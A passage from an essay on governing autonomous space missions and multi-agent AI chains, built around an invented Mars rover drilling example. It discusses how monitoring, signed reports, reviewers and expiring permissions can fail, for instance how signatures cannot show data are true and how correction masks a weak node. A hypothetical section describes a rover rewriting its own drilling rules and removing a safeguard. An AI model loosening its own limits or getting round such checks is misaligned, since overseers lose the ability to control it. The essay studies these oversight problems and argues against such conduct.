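Unless an orbiter meets a cleanliness limit instead, its limit has to hold for half a century, probably long after engineers have stopped sending commands. The team meets it mainly by choosing a high enough orbit, so the protection doesn't depend on a working link or on what the orbiter's software decides.

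COSPAR's policy isn't law, and COSPAR can't punish anyone, but NASA and the European Space Agency apply similar requirements to their own missions. Microbiologists swab a NASA spacecraft during assembly and count the microbes that grow, and a planetary protection officer outside the project reviews the results. For a private mission, enforcement depends on the government that licenses it.

The checks have caught at least one change that a mission team made on its own. Before Curiosity's launch in 2011, engineers opened a sterile box of drill bits and fitted one to the drill, which the approved plan didn't allow. In response, NASA put the mission in a less strict cleanliness category, on the condition that the rover stay away from *special regions*, where microbes from Earth could multiply or Martian life might exist.

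A spore limit applies to the machine itself, so it holds whether one node or five decide where to drill. The limit on where the rover may go is harder to maintain. Scientists can mark special regions on a map before launch, but a landslide might expose ice in a place they had considered safe. The orbiter or the rover would probably detect the ice first, but neither could tell from COSPAR's numbers whether the ground had become special.

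## Who should draw the line

COSPAR, NASA, the mission team and a planetary protection officer all had a say in what Curiosity's engineers could do with their box of drill bits. Who set the threshold for that mission depends on the part of the work in question.

### Four tasks under one name

"Setting the threshold" can refer to at least four tasks. The figures here are invented.

| Task | In the example mission |
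|---|---|
| Choose how much risk is acceptable | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mission contaminates the north bank |
| Turn that into limits | Twelve holes, each with at most a 1 in 12,000 chance of contamination, and none within 50 metres of the boundary |
| Check compliance | Compare the rover's records with the limits |
| Act when the rover crosses the line | Cut power to the drill and suspend permission for further holes |

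Choosing the acceptable risk is a judgement about what matters, and no measurement of the rover could show that 1 in 1,000 is right and 1 in 100 is wrong. Working out the 50 metres takes engineering, because it depends on how far loose rock rolls and how accurately the rover measures its position.

People who seem to disagree about who should draw the line often have different tasks in mind, so both sides could be right. An engineer who says regulators don't know enough to set the threshold is probably thinking of the 50 metres, while a citizen who says engineers have no right to set it is probably thinking of the 1 in 1,000.

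Britain's nuclear industry starts from a stated level of risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually start instead by naming a level of capability that triggers extra safeguards, which can leave the acceptable risk unstated.

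Researchers have written about risk thresholds in other industries for decades, but work on thresholds for advanced AI is newer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, who rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
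| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Authorities should be able to enforce them | 1.46 |
| Outsiders should be able to verify them | 1.56 |

The experts mostly wanted several parties to set thresholds together. The survey had separate questions on who should set thresholds, who should advise and who should verify. But "set" covered both choosing a level of risk and working out the technical limits, so an expert who rejected companies for the combined role might have accepted them for the technical work. Many of the participants came from an expert network run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Their agreement is good evidence of what specialists find workable, but it doesn't give them the right to choose a level of risk for everyone else.

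### The operator

The safe limit depends on how the machine behaves, and the people who built and run it know that best. They also lose the machine if they get the limit wrong. On these grounds, the operator should draw the line.

AI companies already set their own limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that have published safety policies. Companies began doing this voluntarily in September 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, points out that such policies draw on practices in nuclear energy, finance and national security. The nuclear comparison doesn't entirely help the companies, however, because the British figures come from the regulator.

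An operator gains from a loose line, while other people may bear much of the harm. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Digital fairness AI self regulation and the limits of voluntary safety framework* warns that when a model matters enough to a company, revising the rules may be easier than delaying the model, and then "safety criteria adapt to the product". The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey shared this concern, giving an average rating of 1.54 to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds.

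A line can also loosen without anyone deciding to move it. Many AI companies judge *marginal risk*, the risk their model adds to some baseline, such as the models already on the market. If every new model may be 10% riskier than the last, the permitted risk more than doubles after eight models, even though each company has followed its rule. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that such increases can go unnoticed and accumulate, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A review board that compares each new delegation chain with last year's would let risk build up in the same way.

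Operators can reply that a reckless company ruins its own reputation and loses its own equipment. That is a fair point about the rover's power budget, because the company loses the rover if the battery dies. It is much weaker for the north bank, where the company could drill, sell the sample and leave the later mission's scientists with contaminated ground. Operators therefore have a strong claim to work out limits, and to choose the risk when only their own property is at stake, but a poor claim to choose it for other people.

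They seem unlikely to consult those people voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 0% for its process for deciding how much risk to tolerate, because it found no evidence that the company asked the public or regulators. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, private-sector participants were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold, rating the idea 0.5 on average, compared with 1.33 among everyone else.

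### Whoever runs the orchestrating layer

An operator may know its own node well and still know little about the chain as a whole. Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so someone has to see how they interact. The party that assigns the work is best placed to do that, and it can also stop assigning it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents recommends that, when agents delegate to sub-agents or work across organisations, whoever operates the orchestration layer "maintain coherent oversight across the chain". This covers watching and intervening, but it doesn't give the operator the right to choose how much risk everyone else should accept.

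Some orchestrators already limit the length of chains. The companion report describes Anthropic's service for managing agents, which restricts how deep delegation can go and how many agents can work at once in a session. Here a company has drawn the kind of line that space law lacks, but only for its own product, and it can enforce that line because every agent runs on its service.

The example mission may have no such party. The ground planning agent starts the work, but the deep-space relay and the Mars orbiter each revise the plan, and the surface coordinator assigns the jobs. If each of these four nodes has a different owner, each owner orchestrates only what comes after its own node. The companion report acknowledges that no single actor controls everything an agent depends on, and that commercial secrecy can make it hard to test different companies' agents together.

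Before launch, the owners could sign a contract that makes one organisation the orchestrator, with oversight of the whole chain, access to every node's logs and a stop command that every node must obey. This is a good solution if they all sign. An orchestrator needs a source of authority over other people's machines, such as this contract, because building the first node in a chain doesn't give anyone a right to command the fifth.

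### The state that authorises the mission

A government can give a permission that a company can't refuse, and can withdraw it later. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a government also has to answer to other countries for what its companies do in space. It seems unfair to hold a government responsible for a risk that a company was free to choose, so the government should choose it. An elected government can also claim to speak for at least some of the people who would bear the harm.

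Critics doubt that officials know enough, and officials may also be slow to learn. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, the US introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, only after several had failed, including the Teton Dam two years earlier. If a government waited for a similar failure on Mars before writing a rule, the contamination that the rule was meant to prevent would already have happened.

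Officials' lack of expertise is a good reason for them not to design the rover's limits, but it hardly weakens their claim to choose the acceptable risk. American launch rules divide the work this way, with the FAA setting the acceptable number of casualties and the launch company working out the boundaries. Governments can also build their own expertise. Participants in discussions linked to the AI Action Summit noted that governments, as well as developers, can assess what AI systems can do, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

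Competition between states is harder to deal with. If one country requires signed approval for every hole and another doesn't, a drilling company has a reason to register in the second. A country can refuse to sell the company launches, antenna time or components, but that works only if the company can't buy them elsewhere. A national agency that runs its own missions has another conflict of interest, because it wants the samples too. NASA partly addresses this by putting its planetary protection officer outside the project.

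### An international body

Contamination of Mars would affect scientists in every country, and no single state represents them all. A body that represents them all could stop companies from choosing whichever country has the loosest rules. In *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective*, Tricco, Almenar and colleagues say that most questions about space exploration "can only be addressed and resolved at the international level". They are mainly discussing how countries share data, but the same reasoning applies to preventing contamination of Mars.

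The working group at the International Institute of Space Law looks for models in shipping and aviation, including the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under that convention, countries agree on common standards for flying and each applies them to its own airlines. The arrangement doesn't require an international police force, which space doesn't have.

The main objection to an international body is that negotiation is slow. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than ten years without producing a treaty. Enforcement would also remain with national governments, including any that wanted the drilling business. An international body can still be useful without doing all four tasks, which partly answers these objections. COSPAR, for example, sets limits on contamination and leaves governments to enforce them.

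Rival countries may also agree on a check before they agree on much else. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that several countries are moving towards testing advanced AI for the same four dangers "by someone, before a model ships". The phrase "by someone" leaves open who would run the tests, which is most of the difficulty. A common test would still be progress, and governments could begin with it while they argue about that and about what result is good enough.

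### A declaration before launch

In October 2026, Eurasia Review published a proposal that fits this approach. Space agencies and licensing authorities would adopt a common evidence requirement for autonomous decisions with serious consequences. Before launch, each mission would declare which decisions its machines may take locally, what makes a permission shrink or expire, how the team has tested exceptions, and what record the spacecraft will send back.

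For drilling in the example mission, a declaration might read like this:

- **Local decision.** The rover may choose any rock on the south bank that is more than 50 metres from the boundary.
- **Expiry.** The permission lapses if new pictures show that the ground has moved or if the rover is unsure of its position by more than ten metres.
- **Tests.** The team has given the rover an outdated map, a half-working camera and an order that arrived too late.
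- **Record.** For each hole, the rover returns the rule it applied, the pictures it used, its software version and its remaining power.

The proposal would require little of governments, which makes it more likely to be adopted. Countries and companies could keep their own control software and authority over their missions. It would also expose gaps early, because a team that can't say what ends a permission probably hasn't decided what should.

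But a declaration doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. A company could declare that its rover may drill anywhere, test that thoroughly and keep perfect records, and an authority would still have to decide whether to allow it. The requirement mainly helps people check compliance, and it gives whoever chooses the level of risk a definite proposal to accept or reject.

It could also make authorities too cautious, since they are easier to blame for a freedom they declared than for a discovery that was missed. Eurasia Review notes that a rare geological event may be over before new instructions arrive from Earth, and suggests authorising the pursuit of some kinds of opportunity in advance, along with the power and fuel that may be used. Whoever draws the line should therefore have to consider the opportunities lost under a strict limit as well as the risks of a loose one.

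### Standards bodies and independent assessors

Officials in 20 countries can't each become experts on rover drills. A standards body can gather the experts once, and an independent assessor can apply the same test to every company. Neither profits directly from the samples. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization already writes technical standards for space missions.

Pagallo, Bassi and Durante (2023), in *The Normative Challenges of AI in Outer Space*, think AI in space will need standards of its own. They are interested in standards as "thresholds of evaluation", which courts and legislators can use to weigh a technology's benefits against its risks. They describe four possibilities:

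- Space may need rules that have no equivalent on Earth, such as standards for cybersecurity in a Mars settlement.
- Some standards could be softer than on Earth. An astronaut on a long flight might share more personal data with a robot companion than privacy law would normally allow.
- Others should be stricter, because space is hostile and a passenger on the way to Mars can hardly investigate whether an AI assistant is safe.
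- In some cases a machine should simply meet the same standard as a competent human. Pagallo and colleagues call this the *principle of equality*.

They illustrate equality with a space tourist who develops peritonitis, a dangerous inflammation of the abdominal lining, far from Earth, where the only available surgeon is a robot. If the law required robots to outperform human doctors, a robot only as good as an ordinary surgeon could not operate, and the patient might die.

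This is persuasive for the patient, who is better off with an average surgeon than with none. It is harder to apply to the example rover. Nobody has drilled on Mars by hand, so there is no record of how often a careful geologist would contaminate the wrong ground. Pagallo and colleagues also say that the human standard must already be satisfactory, and somebody has to judge that. Drilling near the north bank also isn't urgent, so it can wait if no machine is good enough to do it.

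Choosing between a softer and a stricter standard is a choice about risk. Pagallo and colleagues suggest that "social acceptability" can measure the right balance between human control and a machine's autonomy, but a committee of engineers has no special knowledge of what society accepts. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) avoids this problem by asking each organisation to identify its own maximum risk tolerance, but that leaves the choice to the operator.

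Legislatures often delegate technical choices to experts, as standards bodies can point out, and a parliament could adopt an expert committee's figure as its own, provided that it can also change it. Without such a mandate, an assessor can report that the rover puts a hole in the wrong place once in 5,000 attempts but has no authority to decide whether that is good enough. Assessors also need protection from the companies they assess, because an assessor that depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to report favourable findings.

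### The people who would bear the harm

It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk for someone else's benefit without giving them a say. The people who would suffer from a bad decision also have the most reason to think carefully about it. So they, rather than the people who would profit, should choose how much risk is acceptable.

This claim is easy to honour for a crew. Before leaving Earth, astronauts can learn which decisions the ship will make without them and refuse to fly if they object. Pagallo and colleagues' softer privacy rules are also easiest to defend when the astronauts who would lose privacy have agreed to them.

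For a robotic mission, it is hard even to list the people to ask. The scientists who will want to study the north bank in 30 years may still be at school, and some haven't been born. If everyone with an interest in Mars had to consent, a single objector could stop all exploration. Consultations of the general public also tend to reach people who were already interested. Alongside their survey, Schuett and colleagues describe an open consultation on AI thresholds that drew 45 participants. Eight stressed the need to consult the public, and 12 stressed expert assessment.

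Representation is a better remedy than universal consent. The authorities could appoint a planetary scientist with no stake in the present mission to represent the later mission, with access to the evidence and the right to object to any looser limit on drilling. The appointee might misjudge what future scientists will want, but someone will make that guess anyway, and at present it is likely to be the people who want to drill.

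### The machine itself

After a year without contact, only the rover has current images of the ground. A limit that was sensible at launch may have become useless or dangerous, and a capable AI may judge this better than people working from old pictures. If the best-informed party should draw the line, there is a case for letting the rover do it.

Parts of this argument have supporters. Pagallo and colleagues want rovers to have more autonomy in navigation, where it can remove human scheduling errors. The Singapore Consensus's companion report favours autonomy that agents earn by performing reliably. In both cases, people still decide how far the machine's authority extends. People set limits even on the most independent probe that Hein and Baxter describe, which would devise its own research.

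The objection to letting a machine define its own limits is that they would stop limiting it. Suppose the rover may drill only where its rules allow, but may rewrite any rule it thinks is mistaken. If it wrongly believes that a fallen block came from the south bank, it will also conclude that the rule doesn't protect the block. The same mistake would lead it to choose the rock and remove the safeguard. A limit is most useful when the machine's judgement is bad, so the limit can't depend entirely on that judgement.

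A machine's success at one task doesn't remove this problem. Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical example of a rover that loses its position and recovers it by an approved method. The rover may continue along the approved route, but recovering its position doesn't give it permission to expand its goals, so it may not enter an area whose hazards nobody has assessed.

One compromise is to let the rover tighten a limit but not loosen it. It could withdraw its own permission to drill when the ground has changed, and only people could restore that permission. This works well for drilling because a delay usually does little harm. But a rover that kept tightening its limit on driving could strand itself in the shade and lose power. Before launch, people would need to decide, for each type of decision, whether tightening or loosening the limit is more cautious.

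### A relay from one country and a rover from a company

Mixed ownership may soon be common. Eurasia Review reports that the European Space Agency introduced NovaMoon, part of its work on lunar navigation, in October 2026, and that the agency's Moonlight programme is a step towards communications that landers and rovers from many operators could share. If they do, a rover's owner will often depend on a relay someone else owns.

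Suppose that in the example mission, Country A's space agency employs the Earth team and runs the ground planning agent, the Mars orbiter and the surface coordinator. Country B owns the deep-space relay, and a company licensed by Country A owns the rover.

Country B programs its relay to send data from B's own missions first. The relay therefore holds back the note that explains the north bank rule, and the rover drills into the fallen block. The company followed the orders it received, B never promised to send notes quickly, and A's team wrote the note correctly, so each can blame the others. Tricco and colleagues also ask, without answering, whether fault could lie with a possible fourth party, the state of the developer who trained the software.

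Splitting the tasks makes the arrangement easier to settle in advance. Country A has the strongest claim to choose the acceptable risk, since it employs the team and licenses the company. But if the later mission to the north bank is B's, B's scientists would bear the harm, so B should have a say too. Owning a relay wouldn't be enough to justify a say, because then anyone who carried a message could claim a vote on its contents.

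The company should work out the limits for its drill and B the limits for its relay, but somebody also has to add up the risks. If A, B and the company each design their own part to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing contamination, and the failures are independent, the mission as a whole has almost a 3 in 1,000 chance and misses the figure that each part met. The three owners need to divide a single risk allowance between them, and the Earth team is the natural party to keep the total. They also have to express their limits in comparable terms. Participants in the discussions that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* covers found it hard to translate between thresholds even within one industry.

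An assessor chosen by both governments could check compliance. Country B may not want foreigners to inspect its relay, especially if the relay also carries military traffic. It could instead promise only that the relay will pass on the north bank rule, changes to the mandate and stop orders word for word and ahead of everything else. Outsiders can test that promise. If B refuses to make it, the Earth team should plan as though the relay might drop any of these messages.

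Country A must be able to act on a breach without relying on the relay. If A could stop the drill only by sending an order through B's machine, B could block A's safeguards. The company should therefore build the drill to stay unpowered without a fresh, signed approval, so that drilling stops if the relay stops transmitting. Country A can also suspend the company's licence, but it has no such power over B, so the two governments need an agreement about what happens if the relay doesn't do what was promised.

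They might still disagree about the risk. A reasonable rule is to apply the stricter figure to irreversible actions until they settle the matter, and to continue the rest of the mission. B could abuse this by blocking every hole to protect its own scientists' chance of making the discovery first. Limiting the rule to drilling near the north bank would reduce the damage. Wrongly delaying a hole is also better than wrongly drilling one, because only the delay can be put right.

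### Can a later generation redraw the line?

A telescope mission to the Sun's focal region would last about 50 years, so most of the people who approved its limits would have retired or died before it ended. Their successors would have a good case for changing those limits, because they would know more about the spacecraft and the science and would be the ones living with the results. A committee from 2030 should probably not overrule them in 2075 merely because it met first.

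The argument against this is that some limits exist to restrain these very people. After waiting 20 years, a team that badly wants a sample may find persuasive reasons to think the north bank no longer matters. If it drills there, it takes the choice away from everyone who comes later, which is hard to justify if the team claimed its own generation's right to decide.

These considerations favour different rules for different changes. A later team should be free to adjust anything its successors could change back, such as how far the rover drives each day, and to forbid a hole that its predecessors allowed. It should have to go through a process at least as demanding as the original one before permitting irreversible harm that its predecessors ruled out, with somebody to represent the people who would lose the clean ground. It should also compare its proposal with the first version of the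 limit, because 20 small relaxations could otherwise pass one at a time.

This makes it easier to protect the north bank than to open it up. If the founders were too cautious, later scientists might lose years of good research before they could get approval. But they could still get it, and the rock would still be there to study.

The founders also bind their successors through what they build. Voyager's engineers were able to rewrite an onboard error routine 18 years after launch because the spacecraft could still receive commands. AstroForge's planned probe won't be able to receive any, so its builders' decisions will permanently bind anyone who later has a reason to change its course. For a mission that lasts decades, a working receiver and readable documentation may matter more to the next generation than a formal right to redraw the line.

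## How to check the line on a mission that lasts for years

Someone has to check whether the rover keeps to the drilling limit, whoever sets it, but no inspector can visit the north bank. Inspectors can examine the machines closely before launch. After that, they depend on what the machines send back, and 20 years later the people who understood those machines may have left.

### Tests before launch

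Engineers can test the whole chain on Earth by running all five nodes together with a copy of the rover. Eurasia Review recommends that Mars missions try out an outdated command, a sensor that only partly recovers, and a chance to observe something that passes while Earth is out of reach. In the example mission, such tests might look like this:

- **Outdated command.** The rover has moved, and an order arrives to drill at its old position. It should reject the order and report why.
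- **Partial recovery.** Dust blinds the cameras and then clears, but the rover now misjudges distances by 10%. This is harder to notice than a dead camera. The rover should stay away from the boundary until it has confirmed its position in another way.
- **Extended silence.** The team announces a gap of ten sols and stays silent for 60. The rover should stop drilling and keep its heaters running, and no relay should deliver stale orders when contact returns.

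Faults can also coincide. For a capsule's re-entry, Eurasia Review suggests testing a blackout that lasts too long together with conflicting instrument readings. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so engineers can test most combinations only in simulation.

Engineers should count missed opportunities as well as avoidable damage, because a rover that never drilled would pass every safety test. They also need to check the rules themselves. Eurasia Review points out that NASA's guidance distinguishes meeting written requirements from working in the intended environment. A rover that drills into the fallen block has still met the written requirement to stay south of the line.

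### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, a system makes decisions using real sensor data, and the spacecraft records them without carrying them out. Engineers can then compare the decisions with what people or older software did. The system operates under real radiation, but its mistakes do no harm.

Wall reports that AstroForge plans to run its autonomy system, Solo, this way on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2. The company lost an earlier craft, Odin. Autonomy-1, which will take no commands, is due to follow DeepSpace-2 in 2027.

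DeepSpace-2 had not flown by mid-November 2026. It is due to share a rocket with IM-3, Intuitive Machines' third Moon lander, which as of September was planned to launch in late 2026. On November 12 the company's chief executive still described IM-3 as a future mission, according to Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3*. Two days later, Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) quoted him as "laser focused" on it. Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) reports that a different lander is next in NASA's queue and that four more are planned for 2027. IM-3 has therefore probably slipped into 2027.

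The delay matters because AstroForge can't send Autonomy-1 a correction after separation. If Autonomy-1 still launches early in 2027, AstroForge may have little or no time to learn from DeepSpace-2 first.

Even a successful flight in shadow mode would not fully test the system, because its choices are never carried out. Suppose the rover's new software would have turned left at a boulder, but the human drivers turned right. The cameras then show the ground on the right, and nobody learns whether the rover would have got stuck on the left.

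Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a system makes n independent decisions without an error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). The invented limit for the north bank was a 1 in 12,000 chance of contamination per hole. Showing by trial alone that a system meets this limit would take about 36,000 drilling decisions without an error, but the mission plans only 12 holes.

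The rover would also have to make those decisions in conditions like the ones it will meet on the mission. Simulations can produce enough decisions, but only in conditions that somebody has thought to simulate. Even a large number of tests on a stable north bank would not show what the rover does after the bank collapses.

### What a signed report proves

Once the rover is on Mars, the team can't watch it directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest relying on *attestation*. If node A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B watches C and sends A a signed report of what it observed, perhaps with a quality score. A then has to judge how well B watches, so they also suggest having a trusted third party certify B's methods.

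In the example mission, a report on one hole would work like this:

1. The rover drills and tells the surface coordinator where.
2. The coordinator writes, "Hole 7 is 60 metres from the boundary."
3. The coordinator computes a short digital fingerprint of that sentence and uses its secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature.
4. The Earth team checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed "60" to "70", the check fails.

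A valid signature shows that someone with the coordinator's key signed exactly these words. Unless someone stole the key, the coordinator's owner can't plausibly deny that the report came from the coordinator.

Now suppose the rover has misjudged its position by 15 metres. The hole is really 45 metres from the boundary, inside the 50-metre limit, but the coordinator has copied the rover's figure. The signature is valid and nobody has altered the report, yet the report is false. The signature would also be valid if the coordinator had never looked at the hole.

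More advanced cryptography has the same limit. Tomašev and colleagues describe secure hardware that can confirm a node is running the right, unmodified program, and *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a node processed some data correctly without revealing the data. Neither can show that the data accurately describe the ground on Mars.

The longer the chain, the more judgements the team has to trust. Under Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, A checks B's own work and then checks that B properly verified C's. With four nodes between the rover and the team, the team would depend on the coordinator's judgement of the rover, the orbiter's judgement of the coordinator, and so on. If each of the four judgements is sound 95% of the time and they fail independently, all four are sound only 81% of the time. The team would do better to have every node pass on the coordinator's original signed report,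 so that the team can check the signature itself. If the coordinator numbers its reports, the team can also see when one is missing.

### Evidence from outside the chain

The false report on hole 7 shows why evidence from the nodes being checked is weak, even when none of them is dishonest. One error in the rover's position caused both the bad hole and the false report, so asking the rover again would produce the same wrong figure.

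The team needs evidence that the same fault can't corrupt. Another agency's orbiter might photograph the site with a camera that resolves objects 30 centimetres wide, which would show the rover and its tracks but not a narrow drill hole. Engineers could also wire the drill motor to a counter that no other software can change. The rover could send the count to Earth over a slow radio link that bypasses the other four nodes.

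Such sources are independent only if they don't share a weakness. If the rover and the foreign orbiter both use a map with the boundary in the wrong place, they will agree and both be wrong.

Unannounced checks can help when link time is too short to send every picture. Each sol, the rover could send fingerprints of all its pictures, which take up very little data, and the team would later request a few randomly chosen pictures in full. If a node altered a picture after the rover had sent its fingerprint, the two would no longer match. As with the unpredictable supervision that Calvo and Wellisz studied in firms, no node could know beforehand which work the team would examine.

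Random checks work best on frequent decisions that each do little harm. If 5% of the rover's route reports are false, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 45 checks have a 90% chance. But if one of 12 holes is in the wrong place, three random checks have only a 25% chance of finding it, so the team should check every hole.

### How corrections hide a weak node

Suppose the rover proposes rocks to drill and the coordinator rejects most of the bad ones. The team sees only the resulting holes, and may give the rover credit for the coordinator's work. Correcting a node's errors hides how unreliable the node is, an effect called *masking*.

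Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives an example in which a node succeeds 66.7% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The success rate after review is

0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90

Dividing 0.90 by 0.667 gives 1.35, so the node looks 35% better than it is.

Masking also hides decline. If the node's own success rate fell to 50%, the rate after review would fall only to 85%. With this reviewer, the team sees less than a third of any decline. If the reviewer then broke down, the team would suddenly have a node that fails half the time.

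The 35% depends partly on how Azevedo scores the node. The node's true skill in the example is 80%, but the estimate from its past records is 66.7%, because records count for less as they age and the estimate moves towards zero. If it moved towards 50% instead, it would settle at 75%, and the node would look 23% better than its record. Compared with its true skill, the node looks about 18% better.

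In a chain, each node also starts from the imperfect work of the one before. If every node has the same skill and the same kind of reviewer, Azevedo's formula gives a ratio that rises from 1.35 at the first node to 1.47 at the second and levels off at about 1.5. Multiplying the ratios for five nodes gives about 6.6, so the last node, which gets 87.5% of its results right with reviewers in the chain, would get about 13% right without any.

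Azevedo's remedy is to record every node's results before and after correction, and to base the node's permissions on the uncorrected results. In his simulations, a policy that used only the corrected results gave nodes 36% too much authority.

The reviewer's catch rate is harder to measure, because its records contain only the errors it noticed. Like the healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study, the Mars team could plant faults. The team would switch off the drill, add rocks it knows are bad to the rover's proposals, and count how many the coordinator rejects.

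### How long to wait between reviews

Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before people need to review it:

T = (C − p − λH) / μ

C is the best quality the system can sustain, p is the lowest acceptable quality, and μ is how fast quality declines. H measures how unpredictable the work is, in bits, and λ is the quality lost per bit. For a software workflow that Azevedo reconstructed from 2,400 items, C was 0.86, p was 0.75, λH was 0.046 and μ was 0.012. With these values, people would need to step in after about 5.3 units of time, or about five months if quality fell by 0.012 a month.

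That would be too late for a safe schedule, because T is an average. In Azevedo's model, quality falls below the minimum before the average time in more than half of all cases. The formula also overestimated the times in his simulations by about 20%. Small errors in its inputs can change the interval substantially. If the best sustainable quality were 0.83 instead of 0.86, the interval would shrink from 5.3 units to 2.8.

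The formula assumes steady decline, which may suit a wheel wearing down or a lens clouding over. But a landslide or a faulty software update could use up the whole margin in a day, so the team would need to review the rover after any such event, even if no review was scheduled.

*Minimal Oversight* is a preprint from June 2026 by a single independent researcher. Its evidence comes from the reconstructed workflow and from simulations that share the theory's assumptions. In those simulations, the reviewer's catch rate never changes and no node learns to exploit the reviewer's habits. The case for keeping two sets of records is convincing and needs only simple arithmetic. The review intervals need testing on real systems before anyone relies on them.

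### Software that changes after approval

A rover that runs for ten years will need new software, and each update can make it behave differently from the rover that officials approved. An approval should therefore name an exact software version. The rover can report a fingerprint of its software, and an inspector can compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version. This check reveals unapproved updates but doesn't show whether an approved update works well.

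Shadow mode is useful here too. The new version could run beside the old one for a season and choose rocks to drill, while the rover follows only the old version's choices. The team would study the cases where the two disagree before giving the new version control. The rover would need enough computing power to run both, and it should keep the old version in case the new one fails.

An agent can also change without an update. The coding agents in Ferris and Bonilla's case began each session by rereading a rulebook that grew during the project, so their behaviour could change while the model stayed the same. If the Mars nodes store lessons in similar notes, an inspector needs a fingerprint of the notes as well as of the program.

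### Fewer people who understand it

Automation can erode the skills of the people who supervise it. Tomašev and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 *paradox of automation*, in which machines take over the routine work and people step in only for the hardest cases, without the practice that routine work gave them. Junior staff also lose the simple tasks they would have learned from.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest sometimes giving people work that a machine could do, just to maintain their skills. On the example mission, scientists could choose the rocks themselves for one week in ten. The rover would get less done that week, but the scientists would stay in practice and could compare their own choices with the rover's. New staff could do the same work on the copy on Earth.

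Practice helps only while the organisation exists. Turyshev and colleagues would spread the cost of their 50-year telescope mission by letting space agencies, companies and universities each build or operate different parts. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of closing in any year. One organisation has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, but five have only an 8% chance of all lasting that long.

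If a company closes, the source code, the tools for building it, the copy of the rover and the reasons behind the limits could be lost. The state would still be responsible for the spacecraft under the Outer Space Treaty, but might have nobody who knows how to run it. Before launch, the mission could deposit all of this with an independent archive. A different team should then try to rebuild the flight software from the archive, because an untested backup may not work.

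### Permissions that run out

If the rover's owner went bankrupt, the rover might keep drilling with nobody in charge. Tomašev and colleagues propose that permissions for high-stakes work last only as long as the task, and that the system cancel them along the whole chain if a node behaves suspiciously. Cancelling works poorly on Mars because the order takes time to arrive and a relay may hold it up. A permission with an expiry date ends without any message. If the team signs a permission to drill for ten sols, the rover stops drilling after the tenth unless a renewal arrives, so it would stop even if every relay had failed.

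The drawback is that a healthy rover can lose its permission through bad luck. If the team sends a renewal every sol and each has an 80% chance of arriving, a three-sol permission would lapse about four times per Martian year, and a seven-sol permission less than once a century. But in practice, missed renewals cluster. About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and missions stop sending commands for roughly two weeks, which is long enough for either permission to run out.

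For drilling, that means losing two weeks of work. Other permissions could end at a dangerous moment. A rover that stopped driving on loose sand might slide, and a drill that stopped halfway down might jam and pin the rover to the rock. A capsule that lost permission to steer during re-entry could kill its crew.

These dangers are good reasons to let only some permissions expire. Heating, communication and escape from danger should never depend on a renewal. A rover whose drilling permission has expired should not start a new hole, but it should still be able to withdraw the drill from the present one. Permissions can also shrink in stages, as when Voyager's software switches to a reduced routine after a long silence. A telescope that has travelled for 25 years should keep observing even if nobody renews its permission, because its observations harm no one.

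Expiry also gives power to anyone who can block a renewal, such as the foreign owner of a relay. And it depends on the rover's clock, which may run slow after a fault. The team could guard against a slow clock by having the permission end after ten sols or three holes, whichever comes first.

Somebody also has to hold the key that signs renewals. If one company holds it and closes, the rover can never drill again. If five organisations hold shares of the key and any three can sign together, the chance that at least three last 50 years is about 69%, at the same 1% annual risk of closing. Replacing each organisation that closes would make that chance much higher. The group would also need a way to change the signing method, because a method that is secure at launch may not be secure 50 years later.

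### What an outside inspector could establish

Suppose the governments involved in the example mission appoint an inspector with access to the records, the copy on Earth and the separate radio link.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The rover runs the approved software | Fingerprint from secure hardware, sent straight to Earth | Strong if the hardware is sound |
| It has drilled seven holes | Motor counter, compared with records of power use | Strong |
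| No hole is within 50 metres of the boundary | Foreign orbiter's pictures and the rover's raw pictures | Good, to within a few metres |
| Drilling stops when permission runs out | The team withholds a renewal without warning | Strong for the day of the test |
| The rover chooses well without the coordinator's help | Its choices before review | A rough estimate |

Ferris and Bonilla's findings suggest that the inspector should ask of each piece of evidence whether the check observes the outcome itself or something easier to measure. The motor counter, for example, records turns of a motor, so the inspector has to rule out a test spin in the air. The inspector should also ask whether there is proof that the check ran, whether a missing result would be visible, and whether a wrong result could trigger a harmful action.

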